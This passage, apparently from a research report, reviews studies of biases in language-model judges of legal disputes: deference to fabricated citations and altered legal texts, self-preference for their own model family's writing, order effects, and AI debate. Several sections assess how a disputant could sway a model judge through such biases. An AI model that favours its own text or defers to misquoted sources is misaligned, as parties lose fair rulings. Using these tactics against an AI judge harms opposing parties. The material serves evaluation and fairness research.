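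The error rates may count some responses as wrong for repeating a fake source, even if they accepted a true claim, because the labelling model had information on whether each citation was real. Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with fabricated citations had the highest error rate for every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B was wrong about 24% of those claims and about 42% of false claims with no citation.

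Citations raised error rates least for legal claims, often by an amount that chance could explain, and most for general-knowledge claims. Llama and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong more than three-quarters of the time on true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations.

The field of the source also mattered. DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong about 7% of legal claims when the citation came from law, but about 36% when it came from another field. Khurana and colleagues think the distinctive form of legal citations makes models apply a stricter standard of evidence. This is a conjecture, and the low initial error rates on legal claims may have other causes.

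The prestige of the cited publication hardly mattered. The researchers sorted 480 publications into four levels of prestige, and the error rate for fabricated citations varied by less than 4 points between levels, with no steady rise or fall. A disputant who invents a source would therefore gain little by choosing a famous journal. The citation's format had more influence. Opening the sentence with the citation ("According to...") was one of the two most disruptive formats for five of the seven models, and a bare surname and year was the least disruptive for six.

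AuthorityBench measures whether a model believes a single claim, not which party it would choose as a judge. A model may doubt a citation and still find for the party who supplied it because the rest of the case is stronger. The benchmark also had no opponent to point out that a source was false. Most of the models tested are small or inexpensive, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

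### Deference to legal sources

A party to a legal dispute can cite a real regulation but give the wrong date or leave out an exception, which can be a subtler false citation than an invented book. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models react when the text of a legal source has been altered.

The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law affect one another, such as whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models answered from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with documents changed to point towards a wrong answer. For these, the researchers altered dates, scope or the relation between provisions, or added distracting material. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading.

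| Model | Law, from memory | Law, genuine documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
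| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Every model relied heavily on the documents. Genuine documents raised accuracy by at least 21 points, and altered ones pushed every model except Llama below chance. Altering only a fifth of the material cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the legal questions to 36%, from 88% with the genuine documents.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially deferential in law and that larger models are worse. The table supports both claims only partly. With altered documents, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law. Within the Qwen family, the larger model resisted slightly better, and the two sizes of GPT-OSS hardly differed.

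Some of this deference is reasonable. A human judge who received an altered copy of a regulation and could not check it would probably go wrong too. The worrying cases are the questions that a model could answer correctly from memory but got wrong after reading the altered text. GPT-OSS 120B must have had many such questions, since its accuracy fell from 63% with no documents to 13% with the altered text.

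Models marked down invented citations in the rerun but followed altered law in this study, so the two results seem to conflict. The citations in the rerun added little or nothing to the argument, whereas the altered documents contained wording that implied the wrong answer. Models may give little weight to the mere mention of a source but a lot to a passage presented as coming from it. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies tested different models. If it is right, a disputant who misquotes a real statute is more likely to mislead a model judge than one who cites an invented textbook.

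In a dispute, unlike in the experiment, the opposing party can supply the genuine text, but only if they notice the change, which is harder for someone without a lawyer.

### False sources in court, and the risk to the party

Decision-makers already receive such material. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of more than 1,000 court cases involving content that a language model made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The database includes only cases in which someone noticed the invented content, and it doesn't show how often an invented citation changed an outcome. Many of the people responsible probably didn't know that their sources were false.

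Courts can punish false citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief citing decisions invented by ChatGPT and then stood by them when questioned. A party caught doing this can also lose credibility on points where it is telling the truth.

False citations carry a risk of exposure that order and length do not. A party that benefits from going second has said nothing false, and nobody can refute a padded paragraph by looking it up. An opponent or a clerk can discover an invented case in minutes by searching a database, and software can automate some of this checking. Showing that a real case doesn't support the point takes more work because someone has to read it. Unverified quotations raise a similar problem in experiments where models debate each other.

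A disputant who understands these results has little reason to invent a source. An invented source would probably lose votes with a 2026 judge, and it could bring a penalty even if it fooled the judge. Vague claims of support are less risky. If a roofer writes that most people in his trade would agree with him, there is no source to look up, and the rerun suggests that a typed decision model might give him some credit for the claim.

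## Text in the style of the judge's own model family

Self-preference is the hardest of the four biases to measure, because a judge may favour its own model's text when that text is in fact better. Early studies reported large effects, but better-controlled studies from 2026 find a much smaller bias on average, and some models are biased against their own text. A disputant who drafts a statement with the judge's own model may therefore gain votes, lose votes or see no change.

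### Three standards for the same verdicts

To measure self-preference, a tester first has to decide how often the judge's own text ought to win.

In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from its own model and one from a rival model. Independent experts have already decided which answer in each pair is better.

| Experts' view of the judge's own answer | Pairs | Judge picks its own answer |
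|---|---|---|
| Better than the rival's | 60 | 57 |
| Worse than the rival's | 40 | 18 |
| All pairs | 100 | 75 |

The raw win rate of 75% is not evidence of bias, because the judge's model may write better answers. But the judge chose its own answer 15 more times than the experts did. It chose its own answer in 18 cases where the experts did not, and rejected it in 3 cases where the experts chose it.

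Even those 18 wins may have nothing to do with authorship. The judge's model answered these 40 questions badly, so they are probably hard for it, and it may be unable to recognise a bad answer to them, whoever wrote it. To check, the tester replaces the judge's own answer in each of the 40 pairs with an equally bad answer from a third model. If the judge picks that answer 16 times, only 2 of the 18 unearned wins are due to who wrote the text, and the excess falls from 15 points to 2.

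Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from which of these standards they use.

### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the first strong case that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that also included human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another model's or a human's, without being told who wrote which. It judged which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written.

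The study had no human ratings of the pairs, so it compared the judges with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the same pairs, with one summary from each model, and apply the same standard, the shares they give their own summaries should add up to 100%. The shares added up to more, but two judges with different standards could also produce this result if each writes summaries that fit its own standard.

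GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles, with the correct author as the answer, and both models became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that fine-tuning had improved the summaries themselves, but judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 46% against the originals. The second was that any fine-tuning would have the same effect, so they trained other copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of texts or counting vowels. These copies' preference for their own text still had the same linear relationship to their ability to recognise it.

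The researchers say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Training the models to pick their own text when asked "which is yours?" may also have taught them to pick it out of habit when asked "which is better?" in a very similar prompt.

### Earned and unearned preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with answers that a program can check. They had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right and the other model's is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

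When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. In general knowledge, it did so 73% of the time. More accurate models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong and the rival was right, they tended to choose their own answer more often than less accurate models did.

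The 96.6% offers limited reassurance because some of the rivals were very weak. Qwen2.5-72B was usually the one with the right answer, so even a judge that always chose itself would have had a high share of legitimate preferences.

The harmful rate is better evidence, but it doesn't show why the judge goes wrong. If a party's chatbot misreads a contract clause, a judge built on the same model may well misread it in the same way and accept the argument. That would help the party, but the same mistake from a different chatbot might help just as much.

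### The control for hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (January 2026) tested this possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using the substitution described above. They reran four earlier studies with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Whenever the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they also showed the judge another model's answer that had lost to the same rival. They measured self-preference as how much more probability the judge gave to its own losing answer than to the other model's losing answer.

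On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. In about half of the tests, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

The 89.6% somewhat overstates the reduction. It is the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 tests. In 16 of those tests the judge marked its own answers down, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those tests at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

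The control also changes which models look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a panel of other language models to decide which answers were better, and found less self-preference in larger models. Roytburg and colleagues used the same answers and panel verdicts, and found more self-preference in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

| Judge | Probability given to its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) |
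|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was close to guessing, so it picked losing answers about 50% of the time, whether or not they were its own. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers.

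Some large effects remained after the control. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19, but these figures come from only 58 and 50 wrong answers, respectively.

For the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the bias reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than equally inferior summaries by others. This weakens the claim that the models favoured themselves as released, but it doesn't overturn the finding about fine-tuned models.

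The substitute answers are an imperfect match, because two answers can both lose to the same rival even when one is much worse than the other. To check the match, the researchers compared how often each judge and its substitutes won overall and found a strong correlation (0.85). For open-ended tasks such as summaries, they also relied on language models to decide which text was better.

The two studies differ on whether it helps to have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

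### Twenty judges on equally good answers

Choosing between two well-argued submissions is more like choosing between two equally good answers than between a right answer and a wrong one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of equally good answers in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Human experts agreed with about 80% of these classifications on a set of deliberately hard cases.

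Each judge saw its own answer beside an equal one from another model, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given text both times when two other models had written the pair.

| Judge | Own answer wins in both orders | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 |
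| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither. If a judge is equally consistent in both kinds of pair, the difference also equals the number of points its own text's win rate is above or below 50%. LongCat would then pick its own answers over equally good rivals about 81% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%.

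Seven of the judges failed a basic competence test, which asked them to pick the better of two answers of clearly unequal quality. Four of the seven did hardly better than chance, so their self-preference scores mean little. All the judges in the table passed.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove a judge's general preferences for style and length, although they write that it does. The baseline counts every pair of outside texts both ways round, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that depend on order, but not for those preferences. If LongCat likes answers with many headings and also writes them, it will score high even if it likes anyone else's headings just as much.

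A party that drafts with LongCat would benefit in either case. But if the cause is a general preference for headings, a party could get the same benefit by using another chatbot or adding headings by hand.

### The dictionary study and its missing standard

The abstract of *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points, the largest figure published in 2026. Four language models made 8,000 comparisons of definitions without knowing their sources. Some definitions came from five established English dictionaries, and the same four models wrote the others.

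The abstract doesn't give the standard used for the 73.3-point figure. It can't be an even split, because a win rate can exceed 50% by at most 50 points. The researchers may have compared a judge's verdicts on its own definitions with other judges' verdicts on the same definitions, which would be a reasonable neutral standard, though the four judges agreed with each other only moderately. They may instead have compared how often a judge chose its own definitions with how often it chose all the others, in which case the figure would include any real difference in quality.

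The figure is also the highest for any judge rather than an average. The judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time, so the figure could be inflated if a model's own definitions came first more often than the others. The study is good evidence that at least one judge strongly preferred its own definitions, but weak evidence of how much of that preference was undeserved.

### Familiar wording

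A judge can favour its own text without recognising it as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured self-preference in eight models, found a significant effect in GPT-4, and proposed that the cause may be familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so text that it would have been likely to write gets high probabilities. The judge may rate such text higher because it is predictable.

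*Beyond the Surface* found self-preference in models that had only been through the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The bias did not increase after the later stage that turns models into assistants. It therefore doesn't seem to come only from the training that shapes a chatbot's style.

If familiarity causes self-preference, a party can benefit without using the judge's exact model. The judge would favor any text that is predictable to it, including some written by people. An unusual but accurate phrase could lose a party votes.

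### Labels that name the author

A judge can also respond to a note about who wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) separated the effect of such a note from the effect of the text in tests of ten current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To remove differences of style, the researchers had the models choose story elements instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence elements. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7.

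Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

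This result is weaker evidence against the familiarity explanation than Chae and colleagues suggest. They argue that a judge should have found its own pattern of choices familiar. But every selection used the same sentences, so the experiment couldn't test whether judges favour familiar wording.

The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and its actual source had no measurable effect. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the effect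 on the overall score was smaller, about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the "own" label lowered the scores for feasibility.

Panickssery and colleagues found something similar in 2024. They swapped the author labels on two sets of news summaries. On one set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name, while on the other the swap made no clear difference.

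An operator has no reason to tell a judge that it wrote one of the submissions. But if parties must disclose which chatbot they used, and the judge sees the disclosure, it may act as a label. The label's effect would also depend on the chatbot's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite two studies of such labels. Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges rated text highest when it was labeled as written by an expert, followed by a human and then a language model.

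A party that discloses its use of a chatbot could therefore lose votes to one that doesn't. The operator can prevent this by keeping the disclosure out of the judge's prompt.

### From the same model to its family

A disputant is more likely to know or guess the judge's model family than its exact version. The experiments described so far don't show whether knowing the family is enough to gain an advantage from self-preference. Chen and colleagues left the question open, and Yang and colleagues say they could not separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for its family's.

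The most direct evidence concerns image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can process images caption 4,500 pictures and score each other's work, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions did with the other judges, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. Models in some families also favoured each other. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers think the likely causes are reused components and overlapping training data.

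Some evidence also comes from text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges that never score their own output, cites 2025 work that found a family bias after adjusting for answer quality. It also cites Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that judges favoured their own family when marking answers against a list of criteria. Other work it cites found that judges favour models that behave like them, which could include models from other companies.

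So self-preference can extend to a model's family, but none of these studies measured it on opposing submissions in a dispute. The size of the effect also varies widely within a family. In Yang and colleagues' results, two versions of DeepSeek-V3 favoured their own answers by 2 and 23 points. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 15 points, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed no effect, though it could barely judge.

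None of these studies tested whether a typed decision model favours statements written by the language model it is built on. For Clef, that model is Qwen3.8-27B.

### What a disputant gains by drafting with the judge's model

Drafting a statement with a chatbot from the judge's model family is an easy way for a disputant to exploit self-preference bias. It takes one submission and no trial runs, and the disputant only needs to know which model will judge and whether that model favours its own text. The statement can be entirely true, and an opponent can't refute its style as they could a false citation.

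Knowing whether the judge favors its own model's writing matters as much as knowing which model it is. A party who had learned in 2025 that the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had Claude draft its statement for that reason, would probably have hurt its case if Yang and colleagues' result applies to legal arguments. For a party who can match the judge's model but doesn't know which way it leans, the best estimate of the gain is about 3 points in a close case, the average over the 13 judges that passed their competence test. The expected gain is smaller for a party who can only guess the model.

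The advantage also disappears if both sides draft with the same chatbot, which is likely when a few products have most of the users. If another model writes better than the judge's, a party may do better to use it, because the quality of an argument can outweigh its familiarity to the judge. An operator can reduce the advantage further by using a panel of judges from different model families.

The procedure may remove part of the effect. If the American Arbitration Association's tool bases its analysis mainly on its own summaries, both sides' arguments reach the decision stage in the tool's wording. No study has tested whether this cancels self-preference.

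Self-preference may matter most to a party who writes without a chatbot. All three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. They supported their claim of bias by comparing two judges, but that comparison isn't possible here because no humans judged the pairs. The human summaries may have been worse, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference was unfair.

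Suppose a roofer writes his own statement and loses to a customer whose chatbot wrote hers. If her statement won because it set out the dates in order and answered his main point, she gained from better drafting, as she would have with a good lawyer. If it won only because its phrasing was familiar to the judge, the result was unfair. The roofer can't tell from the verdict which of these happened, and neither can the operator without testing the judge on matched pairs of human-written and machine-written submissions.

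He could ask a chatbot to reword his account without adding anything. This would remove some of the difference in style even if he doesn't know which model will judge. He would have to check the result carefully, since an invented standard or date could hurt his case far more than plain wording would.

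## What the biases are worth when two sides argue a case

The best evidence on legal disputes comes from the appeals experiment by Suttle and Lillis. They found that having the better place in the order helped a party by up to 29 percentage points, but made almost no difference with the strongest judges. With all 20 judges, having the better advocate helped more than having the better place in the order.

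### Fifteen appeals, four advocates and twenty judges

The 15 appeals came from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court, five from each. The US cases and the method of choosing split decisions come from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). In that paper, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 agreed with the court on such cases only slightly more than half the time, so these are close cases for models as well as for human judges.

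GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, using only the facts. Each then wrote five more after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. This produced 1,200 arguments.

For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random, with an argument for each side from a different advocate, and sent the same prompt to all 20 judges. Most of the judges are the same few models with different amounts of reasoning allowed. Each judge decided about 1,200 trials, which gave 24,000 decisions in all. The researchers discarded 35 decisions in which a small model named no clear winner.

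Because every advocate argued for either side at random, a judge unmoved by the arguments would let each advocate win half its trials. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ trials against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.25 if one of them wins 75% of the time.

### What happened when the parties changed places

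To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. They chose this pair because it had the largest gap in quality, so order should matter least there. The prompt introduced the arguments with "one side" and "the other side", so a bias toward the label "A" can't explain the results.

A positive figure in the table's fourth column means a party does better by going first, and a negative figure means it does better by going second. The last column gives the largest gain from having one advocate instead of another, among advocates who had seen only the facts.

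| Judge | Winner changes when the order is reversed | First party wins | Going first instead of second (points) | Best advocate instead of worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 51% | +3 | 34 |
| Gemini Pro, less reasoning | 11% | 51% | +3 | 31 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 53% | +5 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | +2 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 16% | 45% | −9 | 59 |
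| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 44% | −13 | 47 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 16% | 53% | +6 | 79 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 57% | +14 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 20% | 45% | −9 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 26% | 41% | −19 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 22% | 41% | −18 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23% | 41% | −18 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 26% | 55% | +10 | 60 |
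| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27% | 50% | −1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 28% | 57% | +13 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 31% | 58% | +16 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 31% | 54% | +9 | 43 |
| Mistral Small | 35% | 35% | −29 | 43 |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | −19 | 43 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | +3 | 26 |

(The order test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the advocates.)

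Reversing the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of the trials. In the 2026 audit of chatbot judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two steadiest models, changed only 2% to 4% of its verdicts. Much of the difference probably comes from how close the appeals are, though the two studies also used different prompts and reasoning settings.

Suttle and Lillis don't report how many trials they reversed, but the published rates are consistent with 116 per judge. The lowest reversal rate, 0.112, is 13 out of 116, and the highest, 0.578, is 67 out of 116. Nearly all the rates for the first party fit 232 verdicts, which is 116 trials in two orders. A few of the smaller models seem to have one or two fewer trials. With so few trials, the margin of error on a reversal rate is about 6 to 9 points, and it may be wider because all the trials come from the same 15 appeals.

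Some of the reversals are due to chance. The researchers measured each judge's instability by how often it gave its usual answer when it had the facts and no arguments, not by sending it the same arguments twice in the same order. They concluded that order had a substantially greater effect than this instability in almost all cases. But if a judge gives its usual answer with probability $c$, two runs disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning, $c$ was 0.92, so chance could change up to 15% of its verdicts, more than the 11% that changed when the order was reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, chance could change at most 6%, compared with the 18% that changed when the order was reversed. The conclusion is therefore sound for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, unless the arguments make a judge more consistent.

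The number of judges that consistently favour one party is also uncertain. The study's text reports eight, three favouring the first party and five the second. Its table supports only seven, because the eighth, Gemini, gave the first party 51.3% of its verdicts, which is well within what chance would produce.

The count of seven judges may in turn be too low, because the published test treats all 232 verdicts as independent. A trial that keeps its winner when the parties swap places always adds one win to each place, so only trials whose winner changes can show a lean. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, which falls just short of significance in the published test, the published rates imply 21 such trials. Whichever party went second won both times in 18 of them, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than twice in a thousand tests. Counted this way, about 12 of the 20 judges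 have a significant lean, some of them only just.

### From a lean to a gain

If the first party wins a share $f$ of the verdicts over both orders, a party picked at random wins with probability $f$ in first place and $1-f$ in second. Going first instead of second is therefore worth

$$g = f - (1-f) = 2f - 1,$$

which is twice the lean. Before Mistral Small, $f$ is 0.353 and $g$ is −0.294, so a party gains 29.4 points by going second. (Given the size of the test, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 39.) A party that would otherwise have had a random place gains half as much, 14.7 points.

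This gain is large enough to matter even against a much better opponent. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in a little over 70% of trials with Mistral Small as the judge. If arguing second raised a side's win rate by 29.4 percentage points, GPT-5.1 would win roughly 57% of the time when it argued first and 87% when it argued second. The party with the weaker advocate would still be more likely to lose in either position, but arguing second would raise its chance of winning from about one in eight to more than two in five.

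The gain from going first can be far smaller than the share of verdicts that change when the parties swap order. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed 57.8% of its verdicts after a swap, but the first party won only 51.3% of all verdicts, so going first rather than second raised a party's chance of winning by 2.6 points. The changed verdicts favored the second party nearly as often as the first, so neither side could rely on the order to help it. Order and chance together still made the outcome of most of these cases arbitrary.

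A party that doesn't know which judge it will face can expect to gain little from going first or second. Going second was worth about 3 points on average across the 20 configurations. As with chatbot answers, a judge's model family doesn't reliably predict which position it will favour. Qwen3-32B favoured the second party, while Qwen3-8B favoured the first.

All four Claude configurations favoured the second party, and independent evidence supports this finding for Claude Haiku 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of text summaries for which Haiku's verdict depended on the order in which they were shown. In 794 of these pairs, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one pair it chose whichever came first. But in the October 2026 rerun of CALM, Claude Haiku 5.5 showed almost no consistent preference for either position when judging chatbot answers, so a party that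 relied on the older model's bias might gain nothing.

### Better advocates and more arguments

Across both sets of arguments, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. On the scale used for order, replacing the worst advocate with the best made a difference of 26 to 81 points. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of advocacy, because they use the pair with the widest gap for each judge. Over all pairs, the stronger advocate won about 58 to 70% of the time.

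A judge should respond to a better argument, so this effect isn't a bias in itself. Part of it does come from legal content. In eight contests, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen the real lawyers' arguments. That one won more often in all eight contests, with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one of the results was significant on its own.

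Part of the effect may come from style. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them, little more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did, but the model judges also consistently put GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did. The model judges must have been responding to something that these two readers didn't value. Self-preference doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have favoured GPT-5.1's arguments over GPT-4o's at least as much as GPT-5.1 did when it was the judge. That is a weak test, since both advocates come from OpenAI.

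The number of arguments mattered much less. The advocate with more separate arguments won significantly more often before five of the 20 judges and significantly less often before three:

| Judge | Side with more arguments wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54.2% |
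| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, less reasoning | 42.6% |

With a limit of 300 words, an advocate who makes more arguments has less space for each, so Gemini 3 Pro may have preferred fuller arguments rather than fewer of them. The count also partly reflects which advocate wrote the submission, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 arguments per submission and the others between 3.5 and 3.8. Arguments are also hard to count. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions, after which a language model counted the rest. A disputant could reasonably conclude that adding a weak fifth argument is unlikely to help much.

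The study comes closest to testing authority bias in its analysis of openings. Across all judges combined, submissions that opened with a precedent did better than average, but they did worse before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Suttle and Lillis warn against treating this as advice, since a party opens with a precedent when it has a good one.

### Evidence from debates

A second source of evidence is research on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. The aim is to let people, or weaker models, supervise models that know more than they do.

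Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the stories. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48%, when they had only the question and the two answers, to 76%. But the researchers also found several biases that a litigant would recognise.

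As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments. Debaters told to write 300 words did better than those told to write 200 or 100, but longer arguments can also hold more evidence, so this doesn't show that padding alone helps. Model judges also changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, GPT-3.5 Turbo most of all. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident in such cases, but in some it was over 98% confident of both contradictory verdicts, so a party can't take high confidence as proof that the order didn't decide the verdict.

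The third bias concerned quotations. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations, even though they were instructed to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the models they used as judges are now old. But an unverified quotation may mislead a judge in the same way as altered legal text.

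Taking turns creates a different order effect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second side read the first side's latest argument before writing. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, the second debater had a significant advantage when they took turns, with one more chance to attack and the last word.

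This advantage doesn't come from the text's position in the prompt. If the respondent has answered the claimant's statement point by point, swapping the two texts puts the reply before the statement it answers. For that reason, Carro and colleagues didn't swap the arguments in these debates. Courts offset this advantage by giving the claimant a right of reply, but a prompt with only one statement from each side leaves that reply out.

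Such cues can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people written debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early anchoring claim. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one device.

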